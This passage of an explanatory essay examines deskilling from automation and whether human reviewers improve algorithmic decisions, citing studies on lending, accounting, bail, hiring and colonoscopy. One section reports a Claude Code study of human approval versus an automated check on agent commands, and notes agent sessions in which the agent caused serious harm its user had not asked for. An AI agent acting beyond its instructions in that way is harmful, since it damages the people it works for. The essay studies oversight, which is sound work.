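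No participant in this trial had the skill at the start, so the result shows a failure to acquire it rather than a loss. The quiz came only minutes after the work, and the gap might have closed or grown after a month of using Trio. Anthropic expects a stronger effect from newer tools that carry out whole programming tasks by themselves.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans for three online trials, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Most participants could already do the tasks. Some had help from GPT-5, an AI model, for the first 5 to 12 problems, while the control group had no AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. The table shows the results on those last three problems, excluding participants who failed basic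 checks.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, better design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap measured in the first trial is probably too large. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but participants who couldn't do fractions could pass that check by copying from the AI. The AI group therefore kept some weak participants who would have been dropped from the control group. In the second trial, the researchers tested everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap was 6 points (0.20 standard deviations), down from 17 in the first. The difference in how often the two groups skipped problems in that trial could be due to chance.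 The gap was larger in the reading trial, at 0.42 standard deviations, but that trial had far fewer participants.

People don't forget how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour. Some of the gap is probably missed practice, because the control group had just worked through problems that the AI group could answer by copying. Some of it is probably lower effort, because participants could skip problems without penalty and their pay didn't depend on right answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel harder by comparison. A loan officer whose job depends on her decisions might not give up so easily.

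In the second trial, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because the people in these groups must have differed in some way besides their use of AI, even though they had done about equally well beforehand. Those who had the AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89 per cent, well above the control group, who hadn't used it either.

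Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might have been temporary. They cite two education trials of longer-term effects. Bastani and colleagues found that high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse later without it, though a version designed as a tutor did less harm. Barcaui found lasting losses among undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework. The participants in both trials, as in Anthropic's, were still learning.

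*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, over a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose practice fit a pattern that the paper associates with AI use improved more slowly. This was not true of users who had reached elite competitions. The strongest programmers may use AI in addition to practising, while others use it instead. But slow learners may also turn to AI because they are struggling, and records of this kind can't show whether the AI use or the slow progress came first.

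The lender should probably worry more about its recruits than its veterans. An officer who spent ten years reading sole traders' accounts may slowly lose that skill, but a trainee who has always had a score on the screen may never learn it, and his manager won't find out while the software is running.

### An accounting firm switches its software off

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm where managers did find out. The firm, which the paper calls AccComp, is in northern Europe and has nearly 1,000 employees. Its accountants tracked clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, which lose value every year. A business may record one amount of lost value in its accounts and another for tax. If nobody tracks the differences, they pile up for years and become very hard to trace. Official guidance gives little practical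 help, so accountants mostly learn the job by doing it.

In 2008 AccComp bought software that did nearly all of this. An accountant whom the researchers call Sue said it produced a form exactly like the tax office's, "so you didn't have to think about anything at all". In 2015 managers replaced it with a general accounting system to put the whole company on one platform. The new system had no equivalent functions, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

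Some months later, clients and the tax office started asking why the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had been recording the differences between the two sets of figures. The old software had done it automatically, and some of the accountants hadn't known it needed doing. AccComp had to bring in consultants from the old software's vendor, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures now. When Carol, the director, asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report.

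The accountants lacked skills for different reasons. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the firm, describes one accountant who had forgotten how to do the work and another who had never done it by hand, though both would have looked equally competent in 2014.

This evidence comes from 25 interviews at one firm, in which people were mostly recalling past events. Nobody tested the accountants before the software arrived or after it was removed, and some of their trouble came simply from having a worse tool. Research elsewhere is divided. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite studies in which auditors who had long used decision aids knew less, and another in which business software caused no deskilling. They think the findings differ partly because the loss stays hidden as long as the software works.

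### Why nobody noticed

The trouble began because the software worked well. Before 2008, the tax office often queried AccComp's reports, so the accountants regularly learned what they had got wrong. The software made so few mistakes that the queries almost stopped. When one did arrive, an accountant called Mary copied the software's suggested reply and sent it.

Because no mistakes came back, the accountants felt that checking the reports was a waste of time and mostly stopped. As they checked less, they forgot more about what a correct report should contain and became less likely to spot an error. Seeing no errors gave them even less reason to check. This goes further than automation bias in a single review, because the accountants became less able to judge the software's reliability with each year they trusted it.

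Their managers similarly saw no reason to spend money on skills the firm didn't seem to need, because reports went out on time and staff had hours free for other work. AccComp had made one accountant responsible for keeping the others up to date, but it only encouraged the rest to attend outside training and never assessed what they knew. An accountant called Amy often stopped listening in the internal sessions, since the software already had the new rules. The knowledge ended up with the designated expert, who was unhappy about the switch and left soon after it.

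Before the switch, the accountants had a chance to say which features the new system needed. But by then they didn't know about some of the old system's functions, so they couldn't ask for them or properly warn their managers.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss checks less as her subordinate gets better, but she can start checking again whenever it becomes worthwhile. AccComp's accountants couldn't, because they had lost the knowledge they needed to check. This supports the pessimists' case, because AccComp lost the option of working without the software even though nobody had decided that it should. The vendor also gains bargaining power over a customer that can't manage without its software.

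AccComp was not clearly wrong to buy the software. It got seven years of accurate reports and spent perhaps two years relearning the work. In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024), the accounting manager still thinks highly of the software and says complacency left his team unprepared. People who think the more accurate decider should decide could say that the firm's real mistake was getting rid of a good system. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues agree that losing skills a technology has made useless does no harm. But AccComp's accountants were legally responsible for the reports they sent, much as a loan officer is responsible for a refusal she signs, and neither can honestly vouch for work they no longer understand.

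### Getting a skill back, and not losing it

The accountants regained at least some of their skills. They studied tax law and the old software's manual, worked out the software's methods from past clients' records, and wrote instructions for one another. This time, AccComp also made training compulsory. By the middle of 2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving. But the firm had old records to learn from, a vendor willing to help, a director who still knew the subject well, and time to retrain. A lender whose software fails needs officers who can make loans without it the same day.

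Bainbridge suggested that operators should run the process by hand briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. She pointed out that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give people the least practice. This spending is awkward to justify in a budget, because the manager has to ask for more money for a system that rarely fails.

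Practice also has to cover the right skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well, even if they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. A loan officer who practised only the steps of processing an application by hand could likewise have trouble judging it.

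An optional feature that explained the software's calculations did little at AccComp, where the accountants rarely opened it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that a more active approach, feedback that made people think about their own thinking, reduced how much they handed over to AI assistants. This is encouraging, but people who hand over less work may still be unable to do it alone. Liu and colleagues doubt that measures aimed at users will help more than slightly, because the temptation to ask for the answer is always there.

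To keep its officers in practice, the lender could have the software hide its score on five of the roughly 50 borderline applications each officer gets a day, picked at random, until she had recorded her own view. This would add little work, because she has to read those files anyway. She would see the score before making her final decision, so the practice wouldn't lead to worse decisions for applicants. For loans it made, the lender could also compare her recorded views with what borrowers later did, to find out whether her judgment was slipping. AccComp had no such warning. Five a day is only a guess at how much practice would be enough.

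To learn whether the loss reverses, researchers would have to follow experienced people for much longer than a quarter of an hour. In colonoscopy, they could randomly assign doctors to work for a year with AI, without it, or with AI but with regular days without it. They would measure each doctor's unaided detection rate before the year, several times during it, and for some months after taking the AI away. If the rate recovered within days, that would suggest the doctors had only stopped looking carefully. If it recovered only with practice or retraining, that would mean they had lost some skill. A separate group of trainees would show whether people who learn with AI ever catch up.

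*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why evidence like this is scarce. Experiments can measure what people learn, but not on the scale at which organisations use AI. Usage records cover that scale but mostly show how people use skills they already have. The colonoscopy trial would also be expensive, because it would need roughly 800 unaided procedures in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. It would need more than that because the results from any one doctor tend to be similar. Detecting a recovery half that size would take more than 3,000.

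## Does a human reviewer improve the decisions?

A loan officer who has kept all her skills can still make the lender's decisions worse. Each time she overrides the software, she either corrects a mistake or creates one, so her overrides improve accuracy only if she corrects more mistakes than she creates.

### The break-even point

Suppose every decision is a yes or a no, and a wrong yes is as bad as a wrong no. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrules. She corrects *e·h* of all cases and spoils (1 − *e*)*·f* of them, so she makes the decisions more accurate only if

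*e·h* > (1 − *e*)*·f*

With *e* at 5 per cent, *h* at 30 per cent and *f* at 4 per cent, the software gets 50 of 1,000 applications wrong, and the officer corrects 15 of those. She also wrongly overrules 38 of the 950 it gets right, so the lender ends up with 73 mistakes instead of 50. To reduce the number of mistakes, she would have to wrongly overrule fewer than about 1.6 per cent of the correct outputs (15 in 950). Most managers would probably call her careful already, since she leaves 24 out of 25 correct outputs alone.

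Better software makes her job harder. The table shows what the same officer does to 1,000 cases as the system improves.

| System's error rate (*e*) | Mistakes she corrects | Correct outputs she spoils | *f* must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 32 | 7.5% |
| 5% | 15 | 38 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 3 | 40 | 0.3% |

If a lender upgrades its software but keeps the same review process, a loan officer whose reviews used to improve decisions could therefore start making them worse, even though she works exactly as before.

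When a system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, an officer improves its decisions overall only if she is more than nineteen times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one. This follows from the reasoning of Meehl's broken-leg test. An officer who overrides at random is equally likely to overrule either, so she makes the decisions worse whenever the system is right more than half the time.

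The lender can't work any of this out by counting overrides. The officer in the example overrides 53 cases in 1,000, but so would an outstanding officer who corrected all 50 mistakes and spoiled 3 correct outputs. To tell them apart, the lender could ask an officer to review applications the software has approved, then make all the loans regardless of her verdicts and wait a year to see which borrowers default. The defaults she would have refused give *h*, and the repaid loans she would have refused give *f*. About 1,000 loans would probably be enough to show that the first officer was doing more harm than good. An officer might not try very hard if she knew her verdicts didn't count, so the lender could follow them in a random half of cases, without telling her which, and measure her on the other half.

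The formula also assumes that an officer who spots a wrong answer will replace it with the right one. That is true when the only answers are yes and no, but if she can also change the size of the loan, she may see that the plumber can't afford £6,000 and then offer him £5,000 when he can afford only £4,000.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

If the two kinds of mistake cause different amounts of harm, each side of the formula needs a weight. Let *M* be the average harm the officer prevents when she corrects an error, and *S* the average harm she causes when she spoils a correct output. Review then helps if *e·h·M* is greater than (1 − *e*)*·f·S*. In the first example, 15*M* must exceed 38*S*, so the average correction must prevent more than about two and a half times the harm that the average spoiled decision causes.

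Suppose the software approves 1,000 loans, of which 50 will default. Each default costs the lender £3,000, and each repaid loan earns it £600. If the officer reviews these approvals, she prevents 15 defaults, which saves £45,000. She also turns away 38 good borrowers, which loses £22,800. The lender is £22,200 better off, before paying its officers, even though her review made the lending decisions less accurate.

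Now suppose she reviews 1,000 refusals instead, of which 50 are mistaken. She approves 15 good borrowers, who earn the lender £9,000, and 38 who default, which costs £114,000. Her rates haven't changed, but this time she costs the lender £105,000 overall.

Those sums include only the lender's gains and losses. If being refused a van loan costs a creditworthy tradesman £2,000 in missed work, the 38 good borrowers she turned away lost £76,000 between them, far more than the lender gained. Someone has to decide whose losses to count before anyone can judge whether the review helps.

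Dismissals show why the example with equally harmful errors needn't discourage supporters of human decisions. Under California's new law, the reviewer's finding can block the use of a system's output but can't add anyone to the list of people to be dismissed. If wrongly firing someone does ten times as much harm as wrongly keeping someone, a reviewer with the same rates prevents 150 units of harm for every 38 she causes.

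### How many errors reviewers catch

Research on automation gives reason to expect a low *h*. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of complacency, in which people monitor a system too little, and of automation bias. Both problems affected experts as well as beginners. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for people's attention, and simple practice didn't cure it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. They concluded that the two problems overlap and that attention plays a central role in both.

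This is a problem for laws that rely on an alert reviewer. The EU's AI Act expects overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not prevent it. The Act's rule that two people must confirm a face match also protects less than it seems to if the software has already suggested the same answer to both.

A recent study measured *h* directly. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It can ask the user to approve its actions one at a time, or submit them to an automated check that blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.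 Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, which is enough to complete the table.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

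If the testers had reviewed only what the check let through, they would have seen 116 dangerous commands and refused 6 of them, about 5 per cent. Adding their review to the check would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. But they might have paid more attention with fewer requests to read. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed level. Some of that fall may be because people who click quickly could also get through more requests, and so make up more of the later results.

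We can learn about *h* from the study but not about *f*, because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the check stopped a safe command. A check that blocked every command would have caught 100 per cent of the unsafe ones. In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests, though they turn down its proposed plans much more often. Most requests are probably for safe commands, so approving nearly all of them could be right.

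Human approval can be worth having even when *h* is low. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and users refuse 3 per cent of the safe ones and 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. They will refuse about 220 safe commands for each dangerous one they stop. That is worthwhile if a needless refusal wastes a few seconds and the dangerous command would have wiped a company's database. The results therefore show that human approval is a poor substitute for a check that catches more than six times as many dangerous commands, not that it is useless.

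The 13.6 per cent figure may not hold elsewhere. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been more careless than a developer at work. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and it wants customers to leave its agents running for hours without interruption. An independent repeat would be stronger evidence than another study by a company that sells such an agent.

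Anthropic also had an AI model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker, because users chose their own settings and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

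Reviewers can also trust the software too little. In colonoscopy, many of the marks that detection software makes on the screen are false alarms. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 Canadian doctors who had used such software. Doctors early in their careers often responded to every alert, while most of those late in their careers found the alerts distracting and stopped using the software. Thirteen interviews can't show how common this is, but a doctor who learns to dismiss alerts because most are false will probably dismiss some true ones.

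People may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who follows a recommendation to release a defendant may expect less blame if the defendant disappears. Training judges to notice automation bias wouldn't change that expectation.

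### Hiring against the test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to a low-paid service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. Employers lose staff quickly in such work, so they want to hire people who will stay. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged hiring managers to use the ratings but let them override the test and hire whomever they preferred.

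The ratings helped predict how long workers would stay. Among workers who had left by the end of the study, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. These are large differences in a job where half the workers who left did so within 99 days, after spending the first few weeks in paid training. Workers hired after the test arrived also stayed substantially longer than those hired before, so managers who had the test chose better than managers who didn't.

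Hoffman and colleagues then asked whether managers improved on the test when they departed from it. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over an available green one, or a red applicant over an available yellow or green one. Across 445 managers and 91,000 hires, the managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers allowed for the ratings of the available applicants. If managers made exceptions mainly because they had learned something promising in an interview, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better staff.

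The researchers found no sign that exceptions brought higher output per hour, which they could measure for about a quarter of the workers. These figures don't support the explanation that managers were looking for faster workers and accepting that they might leave earlier.

A more serious problem is that the data didn't include job offers. If every green applicant turned a manager down and she then hired a yellow one, she appeared to have overruled the test. A workplace that good applicants avoid may also be one that people leave quickly, so apparent overrides could coincide with quick departures even if managers judged well. The researchers ran further analyses to limit this problem. The firms also didn't choose at random which managers could make exceptions, so the study can't show exactly what would have happened if the firms had banned exceptions.

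### Bail judges who overrule the score

Bail is a better setting for testing overrides because the law gives judges one goal. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large American city where a risk tool scores each defendant and recommends release or detention. Judges there may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again.

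A judge might override the tool simply because she is stricter than its designers, which wouldn't mean she had misjudged anyone. To remove this difference, the researchers compared each judge with the tool set to release the same share of defendants as she did. They used differences in leniency between judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had in New York.

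On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, which means 24 more people per 1,000 released missed court or were arrested again. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than they would have by overriding at random, which roughly means that their *h* was no higher than their *f*.

The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so Angelova and colleagues think they made better use of facts the tool didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey,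 they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges put more on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

These results support the argument about missing facts, but only for a few judges. A court that wanted to let only those judges override the tool would have trouble identifying them. They had much the same experience, demographics and politics as the rest, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The court would need to track the outcomes of each judge's decisions, and a judge with few cases might look good or bad by luck.

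The study also covers only one city and, like the New York comparison, doesn't show whether a decision reflected mercy or misjudgment. The researchers got similar results when they analysed defendants separately by characteristics such as race and age, and when they counted only violent offences, so a preference for releasing certain kinds of defendant is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The medical research that Angelova and colleagues summarise is similarly mixed. One study found that most departures from the treatment guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. Another found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. Radiologists who received an algorithm's predictions diagnosed more accurately on average only when they also had background information about the patient.

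### Child-welfare staff and the faulty scores

Allegheny County's child-welfare staff did better than most of the bail judges. They take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. A screening tool gives them a risk score based on the county's records. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to calculate some scores from incorrect data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the faulty scores than the accurate ones, although they had no warning that a particular score was faulty. This was true even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the recommendation.

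Hearing the caller describe what was happening probably helped the staff notice when a low score didn't fit a frightening account. The tool was also new, so many of them would have recently screened calls without it. Staff who had only worked with a score might do worse. The study measured whether staff followed the scores, so it doesn't show how much better off the children were.

Whether a reviewer helps also depends on the kind of error. When a score is calculated from wrong data, as with the payslip that the lender's software misread, a person who looks at the original can see the mistake. Many other errors can't be detected when the decision is made. For example, a borrower with excellent accounts may default because he breaks his back eight months later. If 40 of the software's 50 mistakes are of this kind, an officer who spots every detectable error will catch only 10 of the 50. Her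 *h* therefore can't exceed 20 per cent, and she has to keep *f* below about 1.1 per cent to do any good. A reviewer whose job is to look for misread documents may help even where one who tries to outguess the prediction does harm.

### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together on the same task. Many experiments tested several arrangements, so the analysis covers 370 results. They expressed each result in standard deviations so that tasks with different scoring could be compared. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

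The combinations of people and automated systems did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. On average, an organisation that cared only about performance on these tasks would have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

Two experiments in the analysis show how this can happen. They used the same screen layout, the same participant pool, and equally accurate AI systems.

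| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI helped people a great deal with the hotel reviews, but a comparison of only the first and last columns misses that people lowered the AI's score by four points. They changed more of its correct answers to wrong ones than they corrected. With the birds, people raised the AI's score by 17 points. The AI was wrong 27 times in 100, so they must have caught at least 17 of those 27 errors, which puts their *h* at 63 per cent or more.

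The same split appeared across the whole analysis. The combination outperformed people by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI alone, but fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, Green was right to worry about staff who have to check software that outperforms them.

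The type of task also mattered. When people had to choose between fixed options, as a loan officer does, combinations of people and AI did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. When they had to create something, such as text or an image, combinations did 0.19 better, although that gain could be due to chance. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or how confident it was, made no significant difference. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task, which is too few to show whether that works better.

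The average is a poor guide to any single system, because results varied widely between experiments and chance explains almost none of that variation. The comparison is also demanding because it assumes an organisation already knows whether the person or the AI is better. Most experiments scored overall accuracy, which treats all mistakes alike. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions, people may be worth including even if they lower average accuracy, provided that they prevent rare and very harmful errors. The more optimistic comparison with people alone may overstate how much AI helps, because the researchers found signs that journals had favoured studies in which AI helped people.

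It's unclear how far these results apply to the systems organisations use now. The experiments ended in mid-2023, and AI has since become much better at many tasks. If it now outperforms people on more of them, more workplaces will resemble the hotel-review experiment rather than the bird one. Anthropic's 2026 test fits that pattern, since the automated check was far better than the testers, who would have added almost nothing to it. But the test covered only one narrow task.

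Newer systems also allow kinds of cooperation that the experiments rarely tried, since only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro argues that generative AI works better with people than older software does, because they can draft, edit and revise together. That may help an analyst writing a report for the credit committee. It is less useful to an officer deciding whether to approve the plumber's loan, although she could now ask the software to explain its recommendation and argue with the answer. A persuasive explanation might help her find a mistake or lead her to drop a correct objection, and experiments with older systems can't show which would happen more often.

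## What turns a case-level sign-off into a real decision

The loan officer who corrected 15 of the software's mistakes and overturned 38 of its correct answers worked under conditions her employer had chosen, including how long she had for each file, what she could see and what would happen to her if she disagreed. Better conditions might help her catch more errors, or overturn fewer correct answers, with the same software.

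The EDPS organised its 2025 briefing around the mistaken assumptions that reviewers can do the task, know what to do, have the authority to overrule the system and want to protect the people affected. For those assumptions to hold, a reviewer needs time, information that doesn't come only from the system, competence, the power to refuse and no penalty for refusing. Much of the briefing's evidence consists of single cases, which show how one of these conditions can fail but not how often.

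### Eleven seconds a file

Anyone with a calculator can check whether reviewers have enough time. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to read an application, look at the payslips and make up her mind. For 10,000 applications a day, that comes to

10,000 × 5 minutes = 50,000 minutes ≈ 833 hours ≈ 104 eight-hour working days

The lender would need 104 officers who did nothing else, and it has 20. If it cut the team to four, each file would get 11.5 seconds, and training would not help at that speed. At five minutes a file, the 20 officers can read 1,920 files a day. If the lender's rules require more sign-offs than that, officers will sign off some files without properly reading them.

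A reviewer's load can also start out reasonable and then grow. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a target of using AI to double engineers' output within a year. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled, and the total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review as before.

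| Share of all changes | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. This doesn't prove rubber-stamping, since a good change may need no comment. Engineers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. People who would leave decisions to whichever of the human or the system is more accurate could say that the company had been reviewing more than it needed to. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.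 They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and didn't assign the tools at random.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. Among people running fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Review therefore seems to be least common where people rely on automation most.

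### Something to check the score against

Ten minutes won't help an officer who can see only the score. If her screen also lists the software's reasons, she can check whether they fit the score, but she won't discover that the software misread £3,800 as £380 unless she can open the payslip. The child-welfare staff who resisted faulty scores could listen to the caller, and the few bail judges who outperformed their risk tool probably used facts it didn't have.

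An explanation from the system is a poor substitute for such facts. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case notes. When a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. Providing independent information takes more time and work than providing an explanation, because the lender has to collect the documents and let officers telephone applicants. A call to the plumber could easily take longer than five minutes.

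A competent officer understands both lending and how this particular software goes wrong. Since 2010, the Basque Country has used a tool to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. Judges and police officers there reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its results, and sometimes followed them uncritically. The EDPS recommends showing trainees cases in which the system failed, and cites research in which this reduced automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions didn't prevent the bias. Seeing a system fail may teach people more than being warned that it can. The officer also needs enough practice without the software to form her own view.

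### Being allowed to say no

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override the algorithm, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do it. Because they feared scrutiny from above, some local managers discouraged or banned overrides, which left their advisers with almost no real authority.

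A manager can also discourage refusals without banning them. Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme were formally responsible for checking its debt notices, but their performance targets were based on the number issued, so anyone who stopped to check a notice fell behind. Many processed notices without a proper review.

The lender could create a similar problem by accident. Suppose an officer approves the plumber against the software's advice, and he defaults on a loan with her name on it. If she had refused him, nobody would have found out whether he would have repaid. An officer who wants to keep her job may therefore sign off on a refusal she thinks is wrong. The lender could weaken this incentive by judging her overrides on the reasons she recorded at the time, and by also asking her to justify some of the decisions where she agreed with the software.

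Even a reviewer who is free to refuse may not want to. The European Commission's research centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that feature. According to the EDPS, the professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first. The lender therefore has to really want its officers to protect applicants as well as profits, and has to tell them so.

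### Making people think before they agree

A reviewer who has all five things may still glance at the score and agree. One remedy is to make her record a decision before she sees the recommendation, so that the score can't influence it. She can then re-examine the files where the two differ. But deciding first could also make her defensive, since people sometimes resist unrequested advice that contradicts them.

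*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this method and two other prompts to reflect. The study showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the suggestion. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

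| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Prompt to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The prompts more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected. But people with prompts still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI, and the prompts made no real difference to overall accuracy. The totals imply that when the AI was right, people did slightly worse with prompts than without them, at roughly 67 per cent against 72, though that could be chance.

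The three prompts worked about equally well, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to a short wait. Participants found the prompts more complicated to use, and people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. A lender that let its officers choose the design they liked best might therefore end up with the one that let the most errors through. The prompts helped more when people enjoyed hard thinking.

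A 30-second wait on each of 1,920 files a day would take 16 hours, or two officers' full working day. Deciding first adds more time if officers currently skim, because they would have to read every file. Buçinca and colleagues tested members of the public on nutrition, so experienced loan officers might respond differently.

### Planted mistakes

People who rarely see an error get worse at spotting one. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of the targets in a search when targets appear in a tenth of the images or fewer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed to remove this effect, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at.

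A more promising remedy is to plant errors. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T on only one screen in ten. Each student also did a version with 50 extra screens, and after each of these the computer showed whether there had been a T and where. With the extra screens, the students found more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed rare. Later experiments suggested that the extra screens worked by making Ts seem more common, and that they mostly helped people find targets similar to the planted ones. So planting misread payslips probably wouldn't make loan officers better at noticing forged bank statements.

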